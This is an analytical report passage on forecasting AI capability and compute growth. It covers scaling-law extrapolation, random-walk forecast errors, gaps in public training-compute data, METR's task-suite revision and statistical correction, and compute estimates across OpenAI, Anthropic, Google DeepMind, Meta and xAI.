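Even if laboratories share the same slopes for model size and data, their slopes for compute can differ. Cai and colleagues found that mathematical skill depended more on the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning more on model size. Two laboratories could therefore increase compute equally and improve at different rates in mathematics, depending on how they divided it between model size and data. Models from different developers also have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. The paper presents this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things, but it is still a reason not to apply a general capability trend to one skill at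 another laboratory.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also tested how long these laws last. Without separating models by family, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of compute. It fitted this boundary to open-weight models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months, within the same range of compute. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A boundary that was far too high would also pass this test, because 100% is within two points of 98%, but a second measure that penalizes distance from the boundary was stable too.

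In mathematics the boundary kept rising, meaning that later models scored higher with the same compute. This gives a follower one way to catch up without matching the leader's spending. A score level taken from the leader's old models would therefore understate what the follower can do with the same compute today. Zhang and colleagues note that a new training method could shift the other boundaries too.

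*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed equations with a neural network that learns from many training runs how accuracy develops, then extrapolates a new run. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped law, and it also worked for model families absent from its training data. But it needs early results from the new run, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model.

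All of this work describes gains from compute within a model family, mostly among open-weight models. A laboratory also progresses by replacing one family with a better one, and forecasting its progress requires forecasting its compute too. Research on older technologies also lacks a forecast of the input that drives progress. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests cost forecasts based on cumulative production, but assumes that future production is known in advance.

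### How forecast errors grow

Other series can also show how large a forecast's error is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

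Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. In an ordinary regression, a bad year has no effect on the next one, because the trend line stays where it is. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. With m past changes and a horizon of τ years, the variance of the forecast error is roughly

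σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ shocks before the forecast date. The second comes from estimating μ as the average of m past changes. That average has variance σ²/m, and forecasting τ periods ahead multiplies its error by τ. The second term is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the record. If σ also has to be estimated, the expected squared error rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which has no finite value for three or fewer past changes.

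The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond could account for this by assuming that good and bad years come in runs, to the same degree in every technology. They found no significant bias for the first 11 years, after which progress was somewhat slower than forecast. Longer records gave better forecasts, as one would expect if growth rates are stable. Using 33 past changes in the price of solar panels, they estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

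The results probably make extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its costs had fallen, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose.

The formula gives a wider range than regression for the seven time horizons fitted earlier. They rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes in 986 days, or one doubling every 151 days. Continued from 320 minutes, that gives 28 hours in late November 2026, compared with 33 from the regression line. Because the models came out at uneven intervals, the 2.7 years between the first and the last take the place of m. The shocks have a standard deviation of 1.53 doublings over a year, so the variance one year ahead is

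1.53² × (1 + 1²/2.7) ≈ 3.2

The standard deviation is therefore about 1.8 doublings. Multiplying this by 2.57, the multiplier for so few data points, gives a 95% interval that extends 4.6 doublings either way, from about 1 hour to about 700 hours. The regression's interval extended 3.4 doublings either way.

The lower end of this interval is impossible for a frontier series, because a record of more than five hours can't fall to one hour. The random walk also treats every deviation as permanent, although some are errors in METR's measurements that don't carry over to the next model. Both problems make the interval too wide. On the other hand, the formula assumes a constant growth rate, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models. AI is also improving faster than any technology in the hindcasts. The fastest of those, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3x a year, while METR's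 slowest trend is 3.6x a year. Shocks were larger in technologies that improved faster, almost in proportion to their rate of improvement, so noise estimated from slower ones could be much too low for AI.

The formula also shows how much pooling can help a new laboratory. Suppose the laboratory with the slope of 0.9 has only two yearly changes on record. A standard error of 0.3 in the slope then implies shocks of about 0.42 orders of magnitude a year. In a forecast three years ahead, the shocks contribute 0.54 to the variance and uncertainty about the slope adds 0.81. Pooling reduces the slope's contribution to 0.08 but leaves the shocks' contribution unchanged. The typical error falls from a factor of 14 to a factor of 6, and more data from other laboratories could not bring it below a factor of 5.

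## Missing, estimated and revised data

Many of the figures used in regression, pooling and scaling laws are outsiders' estimates, and a whole series can shift when an evaluator replaces its test tasks or finds a mistake in its code. These methods take the data as given, so a forecaster who overlooks such a revision may mistake it for a change in AI progress.

### What the public record contains

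Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis, so *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* audits the data instead. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Relating compute to capability requires figures for both from the same model, but Costa found both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% time horizon for only seven systems.

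| | Compute and horizon | Horizon only | Compute only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 19 | 1 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| All | 7 | 19 | 36 | 62 |

All 35 open-weight systems have a compute figure, but 19 of the 27 closed ones do not, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Horizons are available for 26 of the closed systems but for none of the open-weight ones. METR has tested open-weight models, and its update log lists DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, all in 2025. But METR measured them on an older set of tasks, and Costa used horizons from the current set.

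The evidence also comes mostly from one source. Of the audit's 71 quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's time-horizon program and only six from peer-reviewed publications. Costa sums the squared shares of all the sources and gets 0.542, equivalent to 1.85 sources contributing equally. Even 52 may overstate how much separate evidence METR provides, because 26 models with a 50% and an 80% horizon each would produce exactly 52 results, and METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. If METR's tasks suit one kind of model, all of these results share the error.

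Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and its audit sample of 62 systems is incomplete. Costa chose the systems partly because they had the records needed for the planned forecast, and lists four known releases that the sample leaves out. If anything, this selection makes the record look more complete than it is. Nearly every closed system in the sample has a METR horizon, but METR names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one.

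### Why the gaps are not random

If compute figures were missing at random, a forecaster would lose precision but could still estimate the right slope. In practice, whether a figure exists depends on the laboratory, the country and the year. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the model's size and the amount of training data, and from these anyone can estimate

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

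where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters and read 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4×10^22 FLOP. Closed developers now rarely publish either number, although OpenAI still gave both for GPT-3 in 2020. And because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese while most leading closed ones are American, the gap partly follows national borders.

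Leaving out models without compute figures changes which laboratories the trend describes. The fit would rely on open-weight models and older closed ones, so its slope might be a poor guide to compute growth at the companies now at the frontier. The compute lag between a closed leader and an open-weight follower is also hard to estimate, because the leader's compute figure is missing.

The gap affects the frontier series too. In September 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Growth of 5x a year would have raised the record about 6.5-fold in those 14 months. The flat record could mean that growth slowed, or that someone trained a larger model whose compute outsiders could not estimate.

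### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

One way to fill the gaps is to work backward from a model's benchmark scores to the compute it probably needed. This can be reasonable if all one wants is a rough idea of the model's size. It becomes circular when the forecaster then uses the inferred compute to explain capability. Suppose that a model's score S depends on its training compute C and on everything else that makes it better or worse, such as its algorithms and data, which we can call u:

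S = α + β·log₁₀ C + u

The forecaster estimates α and β from models with known compute, ignores u, and solves for the compute of a closed model:

log₁₀ Ĉ = (S − α) / β = log₁₀ C + u/β

The inferred value Ĉ counts any advantage in algorithms or data as extra compute. On a chart of scores against compute, the closed models lie exactly on the line because the forecaster used that line to infer their compute, so the relationship looks stronger than it did before they were added.

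The estimated growth rate is also wrong. Suppose that tenfold more compute adds 10 points to a score and that better algorithms add 5 points a year. If a laboratory doubles its compute every year, it gains about 3 points from compute and 8 in total. Inferring compute growth from the 8-point gain would give 0.8 orders of magnitude, or 6.3x a year instead of 2x. The forecaster would also wrongly attribute all of the progress to compute and none to algorithms.

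Subtracting an assumed rate of algorithmic progress first helps only if the assumption is right. Assuming 5 points a year recovers the true growth of 2x, but assuming 2 points gives 4x, and we can't tell from the scores which assumption is correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, raise a similar concern about the published figures. They note that estimates for the largest recent training runs are mostly uncertain and informal, and may partly reflect other estimated trends, such as gains in training efficiency. They cite a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x a year for compute growth from 2022 to 2024.

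### Installed compute from power and spending

Estimates of installed compute avoid this circularity because they don't use test results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the institute estimates the chips that five American developers use. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix after a delay of up to two quarters. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

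As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the rental price of chips. The two methods give nearly the same result for 2025 but not for 2024.

| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5x |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 | 1.64 million | 3.2x |

Each 2024 estimate lies close to or within the other's interval, so Epoch AI regards them as reasonably consistent. But the difference is large for a forecaster, because two more years of growth would multiply OpenAI's compute by about 20 at the first rate and about 10 at the second.

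Epoch AI used different methods to estimate Anthropic's compute in 2024 and 2025. It based the 2024 estimate of 209,000 H100-equivalents on reported spending because it had no power figure. The 2025 estimate of more than a million rests mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The two estimates imply roughly fivefold growth, while Anthropic's reported cloud spending grew only 2.7-fold. Cheaper chips, or growth concentrated late in 2025, could account for some of the difference. But OpenAI is a competitor and wrote the memo for its own investors, and an error in it would distort the growth rate because it would affect only the 2025 estimate.

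A change in what a series counts can also look like growth. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and counting those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. If a forecaster started counting them halfway through the series, OpenAI would appear to have bought a large number of chips that year.

### METR's change of task suite

In January 2026, METR updated the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the descriptions or human times of 53 others. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which had a relatively small effect. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the whole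 suite have an expert's estimate instead of measured times.

With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The trend became steeper because the early values fell and the later ones rose. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

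The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days in version 1.1, but this doesn't show that the estimate is robust, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It kept their old values in what it calls a "stitched" trend. If these models' horizons would have fallen on the new suite, as GPT-4's did, the true doubling time for version 1.1 is below 196 days.

Costa tested how the two versions relate by fitting

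log₂(new horizon) = α + β·log₂(old horizon)

to seven models that had values on both. A β of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same constant, which leaves growth rates unchanged. Costa's estimate is 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Applied to the old doubling time of 165 days, this slope gives 137, fairly close to METR's 131.

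The fit uses only seven models. Leaving out one at a time gives slopes between 1.13 and 1.28, and a sample this small would miss a true 20% departure from β = 1 more than a third of the time. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure reliably would take about 31 models. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, which normally makes the slope too low.

Some readers took the new suite as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that uses METR's rounded doubling time, described the most relevant news in the update as much faster estimated progress, at 10x a year compared with about 3x before 2024. But models released since 2024 already had a doubling time of 109 days on the old suite, which is 10x a year, so most of the contrast comes from the starting date. The new suite raised the estimated rate for the same period from 10x to 17x a year.

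### A false acceleration

Joining the two versions can produce an acceleration that neither shows. Suppose a forecaster saved METR's horizons for GPT-4 and o3 from the old suite and later added GPT-5 from the new one. The last column shows the resulting series.

| | Old suite | New suite | Joined series |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (minutes) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| o3, April 2025 (minutes) | 94 | 121 | 94 |
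| GPT-5, August 2025 (minutes) | 138 | 214 | 214 |
| Doubling time, GPT-4 to o3 (days) | 185 | 149 | 185 |
| Doubling time, o3 to GPT-5 (days) | 204 | 137 | 95 |

Growth slowed slightly after o3 on the old suite and sped up slightly on the new one. In the joined series, the doubling time appears to fall by almost half, and growth appears to rise from 3.9x to 14x a year. The horizon rose by 0.55 doublings from o3 to GPT-5 on the old suite, and switching to the new suite adds another 0.63. More than half of the apparent progress after o3 therefore comes from the change of tasks.

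A breakpoint search would probably place the break near the switch to the new suite, and adding more models from that suite would not expose the mistake. Kinniment and colleagues' November update changed the tasks again, so anyone who combines its horizons with the version 1.1 values runs the same risk.

### The correction of March 2026

METR also found a mistake in its own statistics. Until 3 March 2026, it fitted each model's success curve with a penalty on steepness, which made the curves slightly too shallow. According to METR, this raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones, so growth looked faster than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

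Both sets of values were still being cited after the correction. In April, Lee gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours but quoted METR's Joel Becker, who recalled it as about 14.5 hours. The higher number is presumably from before the correction.

Cutting the final horizon estimate by 20% removes 0.32 doublings. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times, so the cut would lower the growth rate by only 5%. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled only 0.82 times, so the same cut would lower the rate by nearly 40%. Revisions therefore most affect claims about the last few months.

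Other errors also affect mainly the newest models, so they can look like a recent acceleration. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, and only the strongest models' horizons depend much on those tasks. To estimate the effect, METR added artificial noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset without noise. The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5 but lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third. METR cautions that the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

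A few tasks can change an estimate as much as the choice of statistical method. When METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at this kind of work.

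Over a longer period, the slope seems more robust than the levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. This widened the horizons' intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not affect the slope. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

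### Corrected benchmarks and re-estimated indices

Errors in a benchmark can also hide progress. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain mistakes, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Scores have stopped rising because frontier models are already near that limit. Lee notes that they have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

Correcting such mistakes can change a model's score even when the model itself has not changed. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, after addressing errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Scores on the two versions come from different tests, so measuring the revision's effect requires running the same model on both.

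Even with such models, the answer can depend on the scale. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. In plain percentages, the slope relating MMLU-Pro scores to MMLU scores was 1.31, which suggests that the new test spreads models further apart. After a logit transformation, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.98. Whether progress seems to speed up when developers switch to MMLU-Pro therefore depends partly on which scale the forecaster uses. Costa treats this comparison as a stress test, because MMLU-Pro also changes the answer options and requires more reasoning.

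Composite indices change even when nobody corrects anything. Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together, so a new benchmark result for one model can shift the others. The scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, add a further effect. If θ is a model's estimated capability before scaling, its score is

130 + 20 × (θ − θ_Sonnet) / (θ_GPT-5 − θ_Sonnet)

Suppose the two fixed models are 1 unit apart and a newer model is half a unit above GPT-5. The newer model then scores 160. If new test results widen the gap between the fixed models to 1.1 units, the newer model's score falls to 159.1, even if it is still half a unit above GPT-5. Actual revisions seem about this small. Epoch AI's tables give OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

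Growth rates estimated over short periods are more sensitive. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, six weeks before METR put it at 1.9. Haiku 5.5's documentation gave 1.7. At least part of the apparent trend in these estimates, the step from 1.7 to 1.9, reflects METR's addition of unreleased models.

### What disclosure laws require

New laws require developers to report more, though not necessarily to the public. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used in training, but they give it to the EU's AI Office only on request. They must also notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The Act requires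 them to make public only a summary of the training data.

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires a public report with each new model, and the largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks. It does not require developers to disclose a compute figure, so outsiders learn at most that a developer has crossed the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows the Californian law, takes effect in January 2027.

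By August 2026, these laws had added little to the public record of training compute. The European duties had applied for a year and California's for seven months, yet Costa found no compute estimate in the sample for any closed model released in 2026. Commercial secrecy is one reason. Infobae reports that when METR studied Anthropic's research, the company defended its redactions by saying they removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

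The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, also suggests a decline. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. But the 2025 index used new criteria and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026, as Newsroom America mentions, and listed companies have to publish audited accounts. These won't show the compute used for a particular model, but regular figures for spending on computing may give Epoch AI a better basis for its estimates than a competitor's memo.

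### Anchors, snapshots and wider intervals

The best protection against a false acceleration is to test some models on both versions of a benchmark and use their scores to convert one scale into the other. In the joined series, o3 could serve as one of these anchor models. Its horizon is 94 minutes on the old version and 121 on the new one, so dividing GPT-5's 214 minutes by the same ratio gives 166 minutes on the old scale. The doubling time after o3 is then 137 days instead of 95. It still appears to fall from 185 days, because a single anchor is not enough to correct the slope of the series as well as its level.

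Using Costa's slope of 1.206 to convert the earlier period as well shortens its doubling time from 185 to 154 days, close to the 149 days measured on the new suite. GPT-4 and o3 probably contributed to that slope, so this isn't an independent test, but it shows why anchors should cover the whole range from weak to strong models. Costa recommends choosing anchors in advance and retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models, which anyone with a copy can run again. METR retested only 14 of 33 models on its new suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

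A backtest should use only what a forecaster knew at the time, so it needs dated copies of the data, because today's tables contain later corrections. Someone testing a forecast from late February 2026 should use the horizon that METR had then published for Claude Opus 4.6, even though METR has since lowered it. Costa froze the METR and compute data used in the audit so that others can repeat the calculations after the sources change.

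If a compute figure is missing, a forecaster can repeat the fit with the lowest and highest plausible values and report both slopes. The interval for the growth rate should also account for errors in any estimated figures. Epoch AI's power-based figures for OpenAI imply growth of 4.5x in 2025. Combining the intervals for the two years gives a 90% range of about 3x to 6.7x if their errors are independent. But some of the errors are probably shared. Epoch AI estimates a 10% chance that OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling and other overhead, which would make its compute estimates for both years too high. The growth rate would barely change if the overhead was the same in both years, but a comparison of OpenAI's compute with another laboratory's would still be wrong.

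## Compute growth at different laboratories and in different countries

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. This was one of the earliest growth rates that forecasters could extrapolate, and more than eight years of later data are now available to test it. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made deep learning popular, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. When a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, and errors of that size hardly affect a growth rate calculated over a 300,000-fold rise.

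OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon end, though it did not promise that the trend would last. The largest training runs still used hardware worth only a few million dollars, so companies could afford much bigger ones.

### The end of the 3.4-month trend

Growth in training compute slowed almost as soon as OpenAI had measured it. Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) counted about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018 and less than one in the next three years. By 2021, a training run would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3's to stay on OpenAI's trend.

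Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, described the trend as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. But by their own figures, the trend line put the largest model at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when GPT-3 came out, and GPT-3 used about 3,600. This 5.5-fold gap looks small on a logarithmic chart covering six orders of magnitude, but it equals eight months of growth at OpenAI's rate. Lohn and Musser also calculated that, if the trend continued, training the largest model at the cloud prices of the time would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, the latter date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

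They were right about the break in the trend. Their version of the trend line reaches a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9×10^25 FLOP, at the end of 2021. Extending it to July 2025 gives 5×10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), whereas OpenAI had used 15. They proposed that OpenAI had mixed two trends. Compute doubled every 5.7 months for most models, while a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, whose compute started far higher but grew more slowly. A single trend line fitted to both groups is too steep if the data end soon after the large models appear.

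| Analysis | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, most models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3x |

The large group has only 16 models, which Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition and justified afterward. The very slow rate that Lyzhov found depends on a single system, AlphaGo Zero. It used so much compute for 2017 that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much three years later. AlphaGo Zero therefore made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward.

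OpenAI's history of the period suggests why the early rate was temporary. Until 2014, most of the results OpenAI charted used one to eight graphics chips, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. Researchers could multiply their compute by using more of the chips already on sale. Epoch AI calls this a possible "compute overhang" and suggests that it ran out at around 10^22 FLOP, when developers began to need large dedicated clusters, though it is not confident in this explanation. If it is right, compute grew faster before 2018 because AI experiments were catching up with existing hardware, much as a follower catches up with a leader.

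### Four to five times a year

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates as in 2022. It recommended growth of 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for forecasts, though its individual fits varied more widely. Training compute for models that ranked in the top 10 when released grew 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024, but a trend line with a break in 2018 fits the data better than a single line. After the break, growth is 4.2x a year without AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, and 3.3x with them.

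The compute used to train language models grew much faster at first, because in 2017 they used far less than the largest models in other fields. Across all the notable language models in Epoch AI's database, it grew 9.5x a year. The largest language models caught up with the rest of AI in about mid-2020, and their compute growth then slowed to 5.0x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.

Epoch AI also fitted separate trends to the largest models of three companies, all with data up to May 2024.

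| Company | Data since | Growth in a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 | 5x | 3x to 10x |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 | 5x | 4x to 6x |
| Meta | July 2015 | 7x | 5x to 10x |

These results are compatible with a common slope but are weak evidence for one. OpenAI's interval ranges from 27-fold to 1,000-fold growth over three years. The three records also start in different years, and Google DeepMind's includes the fast growth before 2018. Adding a break at the start of 2018 lowers its later slope from 4.9x to 3.5x, although cross-validation did not favor the break.

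Epoch AI checked the growth rate of 4x to 5x a year by extrapolating from GPT-3, in May 2020, to Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of December 2023. The result was 4×10^25 to 8×10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5×10^25 for Gemini Ultra. But the growth rate came from data that included both models. Epoch AI's growth rates from pre-GPT-3 data alone are 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives about 2×10^25 and 3×10^26 FLOP, so a 2020 forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.6 or too high by a factor of 5.7, depending on which models the forecaster counted.

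The rate was more accurate in the first year after Epoch AI published it. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from Gemini Ultra gives 4.5×10^26 to 6.5×10^26 FLOP for July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 is 5×10^26. However, the frontier stayed on trend because of a new laboratory, xAI, which trained Grok 4 and was not among the three companies.

OpenAI fell below the trend a month later with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI focused on post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text, and applied it to a smaller model. Five-fold yearly growth from GPT-4 would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the same figure for pretraining alone,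 by continuing the hundredfold jumps between earlier GPT generations.

A running top 1 does not show this reversal, because GPT-4.5 remains OpenAI's record. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would be larger again, but public data cannot confirm this while closed models released in 2026 have no compute estimates.

### Capacity, spending and training runs

OpenAI's installed compute was growing faster than ever while the training compute of its flagship model fell. Its disclosed power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this 9.5-fold increase in power into a 17-fold increase in computing capacity, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. A forecast that assumes the two grow at the same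 rate would therefore underestimate computing capacity.

Only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over several years, so Epoch AI has firmer evidence of growth for OpenAI than for the other laboratories. Epoch AI has compared levels at five laboratories for December 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
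| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google DeepMind's interval is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. SpaceXAI's is narrow because most of its chips are at two well-known sites. SpaceXAI had the least capacity of the five but carried out the largest known training run.

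A simple product connects capacity to training runs:

compute in final runs = K · u · r · f

K is the number of operations that a laboratory's chips could perform in a year at full speed, and u is the share of that speed they achieve. A share r of the resulting compute goes to research and development, and a share f of that research compute goes to the final training runs of released models. The rest of the research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the laboratory never releases.

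OpenAI had about a million H100-equivalents on average in 2025, and Epoch AI believes that around half of its compute went to research and development. If final training runs took a tenth of that research and development compute, and the chips reached 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, all of OpenAI's final runs that year together used roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training run alone used about the same amount, although xAI had far fewer chips than OpenAI.

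The growth rates of the four factors multiply too. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, while r, the share used for research, fell. If r fell from two-thirds to one-half, for example, compute for research grew only 3.4-fold. A laboratory can also raise its training compute without buying chips, by increasing r or f. But final runs take 5% of capacity in the calculation above, so this could raise training compute at most 20-fold, which is less than two years of growth at 5x per year. Over longer periods, training compute can't grow much faster than capacity unless chip utilization keeps rising.

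The estimate of a tenth comes from OpenAI's spending in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
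| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Followers might spend a larger share on final runs because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding that family of models lowers the share to 12.2%. Because chips tend to be idle more often during experiments, final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, the laboratories' shares are close enough that OpenAI's is a reasonable first guess for another laboratory's, to within a factor of about two.

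Spending figures are more recent than capacity estimates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarizes a November 2026 finding that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic's compute spending began to grow faster than OpenAI's only in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, so their spending grew at nearly the same rate in 2025. Anthropic then reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was on course for $6 billion in the second. From the first quarter to the third, its spending grew at about 11x a year. A forecaster extrapolating in late 2025 could not have seen this acceleration in the spending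 data.

Spending does not translate directly into chips because prices vary. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic may have paid well above the usual price for some of its capacity. In earlier years, prices fell, so each dollar bought more compute than it had the year before.

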